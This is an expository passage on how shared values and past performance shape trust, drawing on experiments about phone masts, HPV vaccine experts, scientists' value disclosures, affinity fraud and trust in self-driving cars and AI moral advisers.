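The two advisers also differed in accuracy. The computer drew each adviser's figure at random around the correct one, with a standard deviation of 5% for the better adviser and 20% for the worse. If the true risk was 100 deaths per million, the better adviser's figure would usually be between 95 and 105, and the worse one's between 80 and 120. In the first 16 rounds, the students saw the correct answer after making their own estimate, so they could learn which adviser to rely on. In the next 16, they saw only the advice.

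Besides the reliance score described earlier, Twyman and colleagues calculated a stated-trust score, which is the better adviser's trust rating divided by the sum of both advisers' ratings. On both scores, 0.5 means the student treated the advisers equally.

| More accurate adviser | Stated trust in that adviser | Reliance on that adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Consumer organization | 0.55 | 0.58 |

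All four scores are significantly above 0.5, so the students learned something from the record, but they used it much less than they should have. The best way to combine two unbiased, independent estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. This gives weights of 1/25 and 1/400, or 16 to 1, so an ideal student would have scored about 0.94. The real students came closer to averaging the two figures as if the advisers were equally good.

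Shared values account for roughly 6% of the variation in the students' scores. Their effect appeared in both ratings and reliance, which supports the model's claim that shared values and past performance each lead to cooperation.

Twyman and colleagues also concluded that the two effects were independent, and found no sign that people judge poor performance less harshly when they trust the adviser's motives. But their scores cannot show whether people do this, so the result is not good evidence against the claim that morality information governs how people interpret a record.

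Each student saw an accurate and an inaccurate adviser, only one of whom was like-minded. The researchers scored only the balance between the two, so the same scores can arise whether or not students are more lenient with like-minded advisers. Suppose students penalize inaccuracy equally in everyone, giving like-minded advisers 8 points if accurate and 4 if not, and other advisers 6 and 2. The accurate adviser's share is then 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 if that adviser is like-minded and 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6 if not. Now suppose students are lenient with like-minded advisers, giving them 8 if accurate and 5 if not, and harsh with the others, giving them 7.5 and 2. The shares are again 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 7.5 / (7.5 + 5) = 0.6.

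Twyman and colleagues tested other interactions, such as whether it mattered which organization was more accurate. The experiment therefore supports separate routes to cooperation but does not settle whether one affects the other. The students' ratings of each source's accuracy and bias would have been more direct evidence, but the researchers did not report them. The conditions also gave values little chance to influence how the students judged each source's record. The students saw exact errors in deaths per million, which are hard to explain away, and few people care enough about being sociable to defend an inaccurate adviser who shares that value.

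In the experiment, the students' reliance distinguished between the good and bad advisers better than their stated trust did. They may have relied on an intuition that they could not fully report. The ratings may also have been a cruder measure, since the students gave only five for each source and did so from memory. Either way, questionnaires about trust are an imperfect guide to whom people rely on.

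Stated trust was also less closely related to value similarity than in earlier surveys. Earle and Cvetkovich had found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 when they asked people about an agency that manages nuclear waste. Twyman and colleagues used the same similarity scale and found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30. They thought the wider range of hazards might explain the drop. Another possibility is that the students based their trust partly on the advisers' accuracy, which they had seen.

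### When trust matters most

By the mid-2000s, some researchers argued that trust strongly affects how risky people think a hazard is, while others argued that it has little effect. *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (Earle and Siegrist, 2008) summarizes a 2007 review of the studies by Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher, which found that the strength of the relationship depends on the circumstances, above all on how morally important a person finds the issue and how much she thinks she knows about it.

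This makes sense for phone masts. A technician who installs them can judge the radiation himself and doesn't need to ask whether the company shares his values. A parent who knows little about radiation has to rely on someone, and if she thinks her child's health is at stake, she will want that person to care about it too. The surveys about fish stocks and engineered food support the part about moral importance only indirectly, because they measured how a decision affects trust, not how trust affects perceived risk.

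The part about knowledge has held up less well. It drew on a study of 90 American students by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, published in the same year as the Zurich survey. The students rated 25 hazards, and their trust in the authorities was related to perceived risks and benefits only for the hazards they felt they knew little about.

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated this study in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* with 1,070 people, mostly students in Germany and the Netherlands and online participants in the United States. They asked about 33 risks, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, and registered their main analysis in advance. As before, people who trusted the authorities more saw less risk, but the relationship was slightly stronger for risks that people felt they knew more about. When trust was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was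 0.15 standard deviations lower for risks that people felt they knew relatively little about, and 0.18 lower for those they felt they knew well. For perceived benefits, knowledge made no significant difference.

The reversal is statistically reliable, but even tiny effects are reliable with more than 35,000 sets of ratings. A better reading is that how much people feel they know makes little difference to how closely trust and perceived risk are related. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that people may have come to depend less on the authorities now that they can look things up online.

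The original study measured trust by asking people how much confidence they had in the authorities who regulate each hazard. This is closer to what the TCC model calls confidence, which limits what we can conclude about the model from either result. Pauer and colleagues therefore also asked whether the authorities were motivated to prevent harm. This question is closer to trust, though it doesn't mention shared values, and the result again contradicted the original finding.

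They then looked for another explanation in analyses they had not planned in detail, and people's sense of personal control seemed to matter. The relationship between trust and perceived risk was slightly stronger where people felt they had less control than they wanted (0.13 compared with 0.10). Participants thought they had about the right amount of control over bicycles and far too little over nuclear weapons. Someone who can't keep a mast away from her house may have more reason than a cyclist to care about the people in charge. But the difference is no larger than the one for knowledge, so it needs a planned test before anyone relies on it.

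### What the reviews conclude

The idea of separate routes to cooperation has held up better than the claims about when each one matters. Researchers outside risk management have drawn similar distinctions. Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, examined how far his field's models and studies of trust fit the consensus that had formed elsewhere about what trust consists of and what it is for.

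Trust and confidence are hard to measure separately. Siegrist published a short note on the problem in the same journal that year, *Trust and Confidence: The Difficulties in Distinguishing the Two Concepts in Research* (2010). The TCC model's central distinction ties competence to confidence and care to trust, but Poortinga's respondents rated competence and care as one general dimension.

In his 2021 review, Siegrist argues that researchers should ask what form of trust people rely on in a given situation and whether trust is crucial at all. He also wants more experiments. A useful one for the TCC model would show each person one of the four inspectors in the table above and ask separately how accurate they think the inspector is, whether they trust him and whether they accept the mast. The inspectors' records should leave some room for excuses, as real ones usually do.

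## Vaccine experts and affinity fraud: when seeming to share values misleads

In 2006, American regulators approved a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Federal health officials soon recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12. Parents wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe and whether it would make girls more careless about sex. These are questions of fact, but few parents could answer them without an expert, and the experts they heard seemed to disagree.

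*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people believe the expert who seems to share their values. The researchers decided which expert made which argument, so they could see the effect of perceived value similarity when it has nothing to do with who is right. The Swiss telephone survey on phone masts could only record whom people trusted.

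The researchers described people's values with two scales. Hierarchists think that rights and duties should depend on characteristics such as sex and class, and egalitarians do not. Individualists expect people to secure their own well-being, while communitarians expect the community to help. They predicted that hierarchical individualists would see the most danger in vaccinating every schoolgirl, because the program seems to condone sex outside traditional norms and takes a decision away from individuals. They expected egalitarian communitarians to see the least danger.

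The participants were 1,538 American adults from a national panel. The researchers had already measured their outlooks with 30 statements. One group of 254 rated the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading anything about it first. Another 252 first read a short argument for universal vaccination and one against it. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments, each beneath a photograph of the professor who had supposedly written it and a list of his books. One of the four invented professors had written about the war on American manhood and the failures of big government, and another about sexism, racism and corporate greed. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not distinguish them. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random.

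To measure similarity, the researchers plotted each participant and professor on a graph with the two scales, hierarchy and individualism, as its axes, and calculated the distances between them. Suppose a woman scores 2.8 on both scales. The professor against the vaccine is at 3 and 3, and the one in favor is at 2 and 2. Her distance from the opponent is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, and from the supporter √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13, so she is 0.85 closer to the opponent. Each point of this difference raised perceived risk by 0.19 on a scale from 1 to 4, so she would rate the vaccine about 0.16 points riskier than if the two professors were equally close to her.

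| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Like-minded professor makes the argument they lean toward | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Like-minded professor makes the argument they lean against | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both professors equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

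Reading balanced arguments made both groups more worried and drove them further apart. The professors then widened the gap or nearly closed it, depending on which of them argued which side. In the experiments with the journalist who wrote about genetically modified food, similarity raised trust in the writer, but here it also changed what people believed about the hazard.

The effect was less tidy than the table suggests. All of the figures are regression estimates, and the last three rows assume that moving closer to a professor affects everyone equally, which guarantees that swapping the professors narrows the gap. The data directly show that similarity had a reliable but modest effect. People's outlooks and their closeness to the professors together accounted for about 7% of the variation in their ratings. Kahan and colleagues also didn't ask participants how honest or knowledgeable they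 found each professor, so they inferred, rather than observed, that trust connected similarity to belief.

### How the same rule leads to different experts

If a hierarchist and an egalitarian each believe the expert who sees the world as they do, they will believe different experts. This does little harm when they want advice on how to raise a daughter, since they want different things for her. But a vaccine's rate of side effects is the same for both daughters. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random, so a professor's outlook was no evidence of whether his argument was right (a likelihood ratio of 1), yet participants still gave it weight.

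Outside the experiment, advocates and arguments are not matched at random, and this may make things worse. Kahan and colleagues expect advocates, like the public, to be drawn to positions that suit their outlook. Each group will then keep hearing the argument it already favors from someone it trusts, and the opposing argument from someone it doesn't. A parent could listen attentively to several experts and still get further from the truth, because she chose them all for seeming to share her values.

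An expert who argues against their own side's usual position might be more informative. Texas briefly had such an advocate in its governor, Rick Perry, a conservative Republican who ordered the vaccination of schoolgirls in 2007. Observers thought conservative opposition might ease elsewhere. Then it emerged that Merck, which made the vaccine, had contributed to his campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues conclude that staging surprising endorsements would probably backfire, because people who suspect manipulation take it as a sign that the argument they disliked was weak. The researchers prefer sincere advocates of varied outlooks on both sides, as in the last row of the table.

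Kahan and Landrum (2017) infer that several decisions by the manufacturer probably helped turn the vaccine into a source of conflict between groups. If they are right, the conflict did not arise only because hierarchists and egalitarians were bound to disagree. Which facts a group comes to doubt may depend on which experts and politicians take a position first and who pays them.

### Scientists who state their values

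Participants in the HPV experiment had to guess a professor's values from his face and his books. Some philosophers think scientists should declare their values so that the public can take them into account. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested how such a declaration affects trust.

The participants, recruited online in the United States, read about a fictional Dr. Spence who studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. They then saw the last slide of a talk, where Dr. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions, Dr. Spence also named a top national priority, either economic growth or public health. Participants had already said which of the two they would put first. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted Dr. Spence to do things such as report all sides of the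 research fairly.

Stating a value never raised trust by a statistically reliable amount, even among people who shared it. The table shows how much each statement changed average trust among the 494 participants, compared with a slide that mentioned no values.

| Participant puts first | Dr. Spence concludes | Dr. Spence values growth | Dr. Spence values health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | BPA is harmless | −1.01 | −0.47 |
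| Economic growth | BPA is harmful | +0.10 | −0.42 |
| Public health | BPA is harmless | −1.64 | −0.19 |
| Public health | BPA is harmful | −0.67 | −0.92 |

In every row, trust is higher when the scientist's conclusion runs against the stated value. A scientist who cares about growth and still finds that a profitable chemical is harmful probably didn't reach that conclusion through wishful thinking. Elliott and colleagues offer much the same explanation. If people simply trusted scientists who shared their values, the growth column would be higher in the first two rows and the health column in the last two, but that happens in only two of the four. In each row, only about 30 to 55 people saw each slide, so several of these differences could be chance.

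In a second experiment with 482 people, Dr. Spence recommended a policy on BPA instead of assessing the evidence. People who shared the stated value trusted Dr. Spence about as much as if the slide had mentioned no value. Perhaps people think a recommendation has to rest on some value but a finding shouldn't.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults and a validated scale of trustworthiness. Participants rated a scientist who stated a value only 0.12 points lower than one who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hicks and Lobato suggest that such statements may have come to seem routine because scientists often spoke about protecting public health during the pandemic.

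Hicks and Lobato also showed how easy it is to mistake another effect for value similarity. Participants who shared the scientist's priority gave ratings 0.47 points higher. But most participants put public health first, so a scientist who did the same usually matched them. After controlling for which value the scientist stated, the effect of sharing it fell to 0.11 points and was no longer reliable. A scientist who put public health first scored about 0.6 points higher than one who put growth first, with no clear difference between participants who agreed and those who didn't. Hicks and Lobato found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the 2017 data.

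This fits Twyman and colleagues' suggestion that people compare an agent with an ideal as well as with themselves. Many people seem to have an idea of what a health scientist should care about, and even someone who puts the economy first when voting may want a toxicologist to put health first. The result is not decisive, because the sample included few conservatives and few people have strong feelings about BPA.

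Similarity did matter in the HPV experiment, perhaps because its participants read two experts who contradicted each other about a subject that already divided the country. That gave them more reason to ask which expert was on their side. Hicks and Lobato recommend an experiment with scientists who disagree for much the same reason.

### Whose values an expert should follow

These experiments show what people do, but philosophers have also asked whether it is reasonable to prefer an expert who shares one's values. The answer depends on how values enter scientific findings. Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, points out that choosing a method usually means trading one kind of error against another.

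Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 pesticides, of which 100 are harmful. A strict standard of proof flags 5% of the harmless ones as harmful and passes 40% of the harmful ones, which results in 45 false alarms and 40 missed hazards. A more sensitive standard results in 180 false alarms but only 15 missed hazards. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should prefer the strict standard, with 85 errors to 195. Someone who thinks a missed hazard is ten times as bad should prefer the sensitive one, because 180 + (10 × 15) = 330 is less than 45 + (10 × 40) = 445. The data can't resolve their disagreement, which is about how bad each mistake would be.

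One side of the dispute holds that it makes sense for people to trust an expert who weighs errors as they would. A gardener who fears poisoning her children could accept the verdict of a toxicologist who shares that fear, without following the statistics. In *The importance of values for science*, Douglas (2023) likewise treats scientists' values, alongside their expertise, as a basis for public trust.

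Schroeder, in *Democratic Values*, agrees that such trust would be well founded if people could tell which scientists share their values, but he doubts that they usually can. A value may affect a result through a calculation that few readers could follow. For example, the Global Burden of Disease Study, which compares the harm done by different illnesses, reported in 1996 that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11% of the world's disease burden. The study gave less weight to future losses of health than to present ones, and more weight to losses in the middle years of life than to those of infants and the old. Without these two choices, the figure falls from 10.5% to 5.6%, which even a reader who knew the researchers' politics perfectly would not have guessed.

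There are also too many studies for anyone to check whose values shaped each one. Schroeder makes an exception for openly ideological organizations, since an environmentalist can reasonably guess what an environmental group's scientists care about. But he worries that if everyone chose scientists this way, each side would have its own science, and people would attribute every disagreement to differing values, including the many that come from bad research.

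He proposes that scientists base their main results on democratic values, roughly those of the public or its representatives, after removing illegitimate ones, such as racist values, and correcting those that rest on false beliefs. Scientists could publish alternative results, based on their own or other values, in an appendix. An environmentalist and an industrialist who both did good work would then reach the same main conclusion, so a disagreement would mean that one of them had made a mistake. People outvoted on a value would still have had a say, as they do when they lose an election.

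Schroeder tests his proposal with the example of Sally, who is far more cautious about her health than most people. A study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe. He thinks Sally should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden until she knows whether it meets her own standard. He admits that the appendix is the best his proposal can offer her, and that this is a more serious problem for people whose values are always in the minority. He suggests that democratic principles may sometimes require giving extra weight to the values of groups that society has excluded.

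The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Experts who advise governments answer to people who disagree with one another, and it is hard to see why any one listener's values should decide the result. An individual who must act alone on the advice has a better claim to an expert who shares her priorities. *When is it Rational to Distrust Scientists?* (2026) examines Love Canal, a New York State neighborhood built around a buried chemical dump, where residents rejected scientific expertise. The article treats their lasting distrust as rational because of the influence of values on science. The official findings were relevant both to public policy and to whether the residents' own homes were safe.

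The HPV experiment strengthens Schroeder's practical objection. People were guided by a professor's views on manhood or big government, although these are weak evidence of how he would weigh a rare side effect against a case of cancer. Shared priorities also don't justify everything the participants did. Two parents who both think it 85% likely that a vaccine is safe can reasonably differ over vaccinating a daughter if one of them wants to be 95% sure. Their values affect how sure they need to be, but give them no reason to disagree about the 85% estimate.

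### Affinity fraud

A toxicologist has little reason to fake a fear of pesticides, but a fraudster can get hold of people's savings by faking shared values. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, uses the term affinity fraud for investment scams that prey on members of an identifiable group, such as a religious or ethnic community, the elderly or a profession.

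In affinity fraud, as the SEC describes it, the swindler belongs to the group he targets or pretends to. He often wins over its respected leaders first, and they recommend the investment to everyone else. Many of these leaders believe in it and lose their own money. Close-knit groups also tend to try to settle the matter among themselves, so they are slow to report the fraud, which gives the swindler more time.

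Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. Because the payments arrive on time, early investors can truthfully tell their friends that they have been paid. In the trust-confidence-cooperation model, both trust and confidence can lead people to cooperate, and the swindler exploits both by using group membership to gain trust and the record of payments to create confidence.

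Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, which ended with his arrest in December 2008. His clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. The clients lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had paid in. Many of them were Jewish, as he was, and they included Jewish charities. The foundation of Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor, lost about $15 million, almost everything it had. Shared origin doesn't explain the whole fraud, since European banks and funds lost heavily too. But Madoff didn't have to fake his background or his place in the community. His clients' mistake was to infer from these that he would treat their money honestly.

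His record was no better a guide to whether he could be trusted. His firm claimed to hold the clients' investments and produced the statements reporting their steady returns, and its outside auditor was a tiny accounting practice. As with a phone company that measures its own radiation, a good record was about as likely whether or not the investments were real.

Madoff's fraud also hurt advisers who had done nothing wrong. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker compared American communities with more and fewer of his victims. After the fraud came to light, residents of communities with more victims withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into bank deposits. Advisers who also offered services that can build trust, such as financial planning, lost less. The researchers found signs that the loss of trust had spread through social networks, so suspicion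 seems to travel through the same ties that group members use to recommend advisers to each other. Withdrawals measure reliance rather than trust, and some people may have moved their savings because the financial crisis frightened them. But the crisis struck everywhere, so comparing communities accounts for much of its effect.

### Which signs a swindler cannot afford

In *Trust in Signs* (2001), the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta explained why some cues, which they call signs, remain reliable despite this kind of imitation. Anyone who would profit from a person's trust has a motive to produce the signs she looks for, such as a uniform, an accent or a gift. She must therefore decide whether to trust the signs before she can trust the person showing them.

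Their answer comes from signaling theory, the branch of game theory that studies how people show what others can't observe. A sign is informative to the extent that it is harder or more expensive for an untrustworthy person to display than for a trustworthy one. It separates the two perfectly if a trustworthy person gains more from being trusted than he loses by displaying the sign, while an untrustworthy person would lose more than he gains. If displaying the sign is still worthwhile for some swindlers, it is evidence of trustworthiness but not proof. Drinking first from a cup that one offers to a guest is an excellent sign, because it does an honest host no harm but would kill a poisoner.

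Donations, good suits and a seat on a charity's board are weak signs of trustworthiness, although they cost a lot, because a swindler may expect to gain more from them than an honest adviser does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest adviser expects to earn $200,000 in fees from a congregation over the years, and a swindler expects to steal $5 million. Either could give $100,000 toward the church roof and come out ahead. A $300,000 gift would deter only the honest adviser.

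Many signs of shared values fail for a simpler reason, which is that they are easy to give. A thief can say he believes in family or in God as easily as an honest man can, and a chatbot can just as easily agree with its user. An accent or a knowledge of the prayers is harder for an outsider to fake, so it is good evidence that someone grew up in the community. But a thief who grew up there has it too, so it is evidence of honesty only if members of the community are more honest than outsiders.

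Signs of shared values are more reliable when they involve giving something up for those values, especially where nobody is likely to be watching. An adviser who has turned away profitable clients for years because they sold weapons has made a sacrifice that a pacifist would accept more readily than someone pretending to be one. Long religious fasts can be a similar sign, since they are easier to bear for someone who believes in them. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 American communes of the nineteenth century and found that religious ones lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices of their members. This is to be expected if sacrifice kept out people who were not committed, though a commune's survival is only indirect evidence that its members could trust each other. Dr. Spence's unwelcome finding is also a sign of this kind, because a scientist who wants economic growth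 gives up something by reporting that a useful chemical is harmful.

The best sign that an adviser is honest, whether or not she shares the investor's values, is that an independent bank holds her clients' money and sends them its own statements. An honest adviser can arrange this for a modest fee, but a Ponzi schemer can't agree to it without ending the scheme. Victims of affinity fraud often skip such checks because asking for them would seem insulting to a fellow member of their group.

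Yet some kinds of similarity can predict how people treat someone who trusts them. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Edward Glaeser and colleagues had Harvard students play a game for real money. One player could send money to a partner, the experimenters increased the amount, and the partner decided how much to return. Partners returned less to senders of a different race or nationality, and more to senders they had closer social ties to.

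Raymond Fisman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikrant Vig found something similar outside the laboratory in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2017). They studied an Indian bank that rotated its loan officers among branches, so borrowers did not choose whether their officer shared their religion or caste. Borrowers whose officer did share it got more credit with less collateral and repaid it better, even after that officer had moved on. This lasting improvement in repayment makes it unlikely that officers were just being lenient with their own group. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that officers could judge borrowers from their own group more accurately. If so, the benefit came from what a shared background helped officers learn about each borrower, and an officer who lent to anyone of his own caste without looking further would have lost it.

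## Self-driving cars that make the passenger's moral choice

A self-driving car can make choices its passenger agrees with, even though the two share no caste or hometown. When a crash is unavoidable, for example, the car's software may have to determine whom it hits. Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi, psychologists at Doshisha University in Kyoto, used choices like this to test whether Earle and Cvetkovich's theory applies to machines.

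Yokoi and Nakayachi first studied trust in medical care. In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust* (2018), they asked 165 people to imagine an AI system or a human providing care. People trusted both the AI and the human more when they shared their policy on treatment, such as avoiding surgery if at all possible, but they trusted the AI less overall. A second study with 139 people mostly reproduced these results.

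Two years later, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020) studied crashes in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*. Each participant first read that a car would hit five people unless it changed lanes and hit one, and said what the car should do. The utilitarian choice does the most good overall, which here means changing lanes to save the five. The deontological choice respects a duty, here the duty not to sacrifice anyone by a deliberate act, so the car stays in its lane. The participant then read about a driver in a similar situation, either a self-driving car or a human, who made the same choice as the participant or the opposite one, and answered three questions about trust in that driver. Because the researchers controlled whether the choices matched, they could tell whether similarity raised trust, which the Zurich survey could not establish.

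Yokoi's doctoral thesis on what determines trust in self-driving cars, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討*, brings together six experiments that used this procedure. The first three are from the 2020 article, and the fourth and fifth are from Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems*. The fifth replaced the car with an AI that decides which patients a hospital treats first.

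| Participants | Options | What most participants preferred | Effect of a matching choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Hit five people, or change lanes and hit one | Saving the five (about 80%) | Raised trust |
| 71 students | Hit five people, or change lanes and hit a woman and a baby | Staying in the lane (about 80%) | No clear effect |
| 196 students | Same as above | Staying in the lane (about 60%) | No clear effect |
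| 270 students | Hit two people, or change lanes and hit one | Saving the two (about 70%) | Raised trust |
| 605 university graduates | Treat one patient who is already there, or two who arrive later | Treating the first patient (about 80%) | Raised trust |
| 609 university graduates | Repeat of the second and third experiments | | Raised trust |

In the first three experiments, a car seemed to gain trust by sharing a person's utilitarian values but not their deontological ones. People who preferred the deontological choice also trusted a car that made that choice less than a human driver who did. But in the later experiments, people trusted a car more when its choice matched their own preference, whichever option they preferred.

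The early experiments may have failed to find an effect because their samples were too small. About 118 of the 196 students preferred to stay in the lane. If half of them read about a driver who agreed, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger. With 71 students, the effect would have had to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The experiment with 609 graduates could have detected an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Yokoi says only that the effect of sharing a deontological choice may depend on the scenario.

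It's also unclear which value the participants and the car shared. Only about 20% of students wanted the car to stay in its lane when changing lanes would kill one person, but 60% to 80% did when it would kill a woman and a baby. The duty not to kill deliberately is the same in both cases. Many of them probably wanted to protect the baby and had no general objection to deliberate harm. They agreed with the car about this case but might not agree about the next one.

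Yokoi concludes from the same figures that manufacturers would find it hard to match a car's choices to its user's, because nobody can learn what people prefer from one scenario. A passenger can't learn much about a car from one scenario either. A car that always hits as few people as possible will agree with about 80% of people in the first experiment, whatever else they care about. Even if a car that shared a passenger's values were certain to agree with her, the likelihood ratio of one agreement would be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which would raise a 50% belief that the car shares her values to about 56%. A second scenario with the woman and the baby would be much more informative. A small rise in trust after one matching choice is therefore reasonable, but Yokoi and Nakayachi described the effect in their first experiment as strong.

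The experiments also don't show how much moral agreement matters compared with how well a car drives. Yokoi acknowledges that he didn't compare moral agreement with safety or accuracy, which the trust-confidence-cooperation model would treat as sources of confidence. The comparison matters because all passengers will notice how their car brakes, but few will ever see it choose between victims.

### Matching a person's outlook instead of a choice

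A Chinese experiment found something close to the opposite. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching* (2023) describes 200 people whom the researchers had selected because a questionnaire showed that they leaned strongly toward either utilitarian or deontological morality. Each person watched a video in which a self-driving car either changed its route and hit one person or kept to its route and hit five. They then rated their trust in self-driving cars from 1 to 5, with these averages:

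| | Car hits one to save five | Car hits five to spare one |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian participants | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| Deontological participants | 3.08 | 2.99 |

Utilitarian participants trusted the car more when it made the choice a utilitarian would reject, by about half a standard deviation. The difference among deontological participants was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the result to selfishness, arguing that people like to maximize their own gains but want partners who follow the rules. They cite earlier research in which people preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs. This explanation doesn't fit the videos very well, because the people in danger were on the road.

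A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire and the videos were about different things. To confirm each person's moral type, the researchers asked participants to imagine running against their best friend in an election at work and noticing a mistake the friend had made. They counted quietly reporting the mistake as utilitarian and hiding it as deontological. But utilitarians are supposed to give a friend's interests the same weight as their own, so someone who reports the mistake in order to win may just be ambitious. An ambitious person has little reason to feel that a car shares her values because it saves five pedestrians. In Yokoi and Nakayachi's experiments, by contrast, participants said what they wanted to happen in a similar crash, so the match concerned values that were salient in that situation.

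The article is also inconsistent. Its text gives 107 deontological participants and 93 utilitarian ones, but the group sizes in its table add up to 94 and 106. It also claims that deontological people trusted the utilitarian car more than utilitarian people did, but its averages show the reverse. It is therefore weak evidence against the Japanese results, but it suggests that a car designed to suit a person's general moral outlook may not seem to share their values on the road.

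### Whether a car can care about the people it hits

A human driver who hits one person to save five may be horrified, and a passenger can imagine that. In the experiment with 609 graduates, Yokoi and Nakayachi tested whether people distrust self-driving cars partly because they think the cars can't sympathize with potential victims. Their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, indicated that people saw the car as incapable of sympathy and trusted it less as a result.

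The researchers varied whether the driver was a car or a human, but not how sympathetic it seemed. Someone uneasy about self-driving cars might rate them low on both sympathy and trust without either rating causing the other. A better test would compare a callous human driver with a compassionate one to see whether the callous one loses as much trust as the car.

If people do care about sympathy, they could have two different reasons. They may treat it as evidence of future choices, because a driver who feels for pedestrians will probably protect them in situations that nobody foresaw. Or they may think that whoever decides that someone should die ought to feel the weight of it, even if the decision would be the same. A long record of choices that the passenger agrees with should close most of the gap in trust between car and human if people have the first reason, but not if they have the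 second. None of Yokoi and Nakayachi's experiments can distinguish between the two, because participants read about only one decision.

A machine's lack of feeling may also count in its favor. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared two jobs, making moral decisions and checking that moral rules are followed. In one study of 302 people, the preference for AI was about a third of a standard deviation higher for checking than for deciding. When explaining their answers, 35% of the checking group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the deciding group. Others thought that moral decisions need humans because such decisions are emotional, subjective and complex. People may therefore see the same machine as too cold to decide who gets hurt but ideal, because it is impartial, for checking that someone else has followed the rules.

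How a machine communicates also affects how much feeling people see in it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes research in which participants compared a warm chatbot with a competent one. When little was at stake, they tended to see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotions and more trustworthy. When the stakes were high, they saw more emotional capacity in the competent one, especially if it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. A manufacturer could thus change how much sympathy people see in a system by changing its tone, without changing its choices.

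### AI moral advisers

An AI adviser has less power than a self-driving car, because people can ignore its advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom, on whether people would trust such an adviser. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. They said what should be done, and then read a recommendation with a short justification. Some participants believed it came from a human expert and others from an AI. They then rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

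The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping. In one, a woman must choose between a week of building houses for charity and a week with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much trust rose with agreement and how much higher it was for human advisers.

| Type of dilemma | One standard deviation more agreement | Human adviser instead of AI |
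|---|---|---|
| Killing one person as a side effect of saving others (first study) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Killing one person as the means of saving others (first study) | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Killing one person as the means of saving others (second study) | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Helping strangers or people close to oneself (second study) | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Complete disagreement and complete agreement are roughly three standard deviations apart, so agreement could affect trust several times as much as whether the adviser was human. Agreement also raised trust in AI advisers about as much as in human ones, with no reliable difference in any of the four comparisons. This supports Yokoi and Nakayachi's finding that similarity increases trust in machines too, and that people trust machines less to begin with. Participants would also blame someone more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice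 from a human.

Participants who agreed with a human adviser expected to agree with that person again on a different moral problem, but they were less inclined to expect this of an AI that had given the same advice. Myers and Everett suggest that people think good moral advice is more likely to be a fluke when it comes from an AI. Participants trusted an adviser most when they agreed with the advice and expected to agree again. This fits the idea that people value sympathy as evidence about choices they haven't seen yet, although nobody asked these participants about sympathy.

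Another reason for the lower trust may be that people expect AI to decide by counting lives. In the last study, 377 people judged four unlabeled advisers on whether an employee should kill a randomly chosen colleague to stop a gunman from blowing up everyone else. The scenarios varied in the number of lives at stake and whether the employee was a man or a woman. Almost half the participants (48.5%) thought the adviser who always recommended killing was the likeliest to be an AI. The adviser who always opposed it was the most trusted and was most often picked as the likeliest human (38.2%). In an earlier, smaller study without an adviser who always favored killing, participants instead picked the one who changed his mind for no good reason as the likeliest AI. People may sense that machines reason about morality differently than they do without having a settled idea of how.

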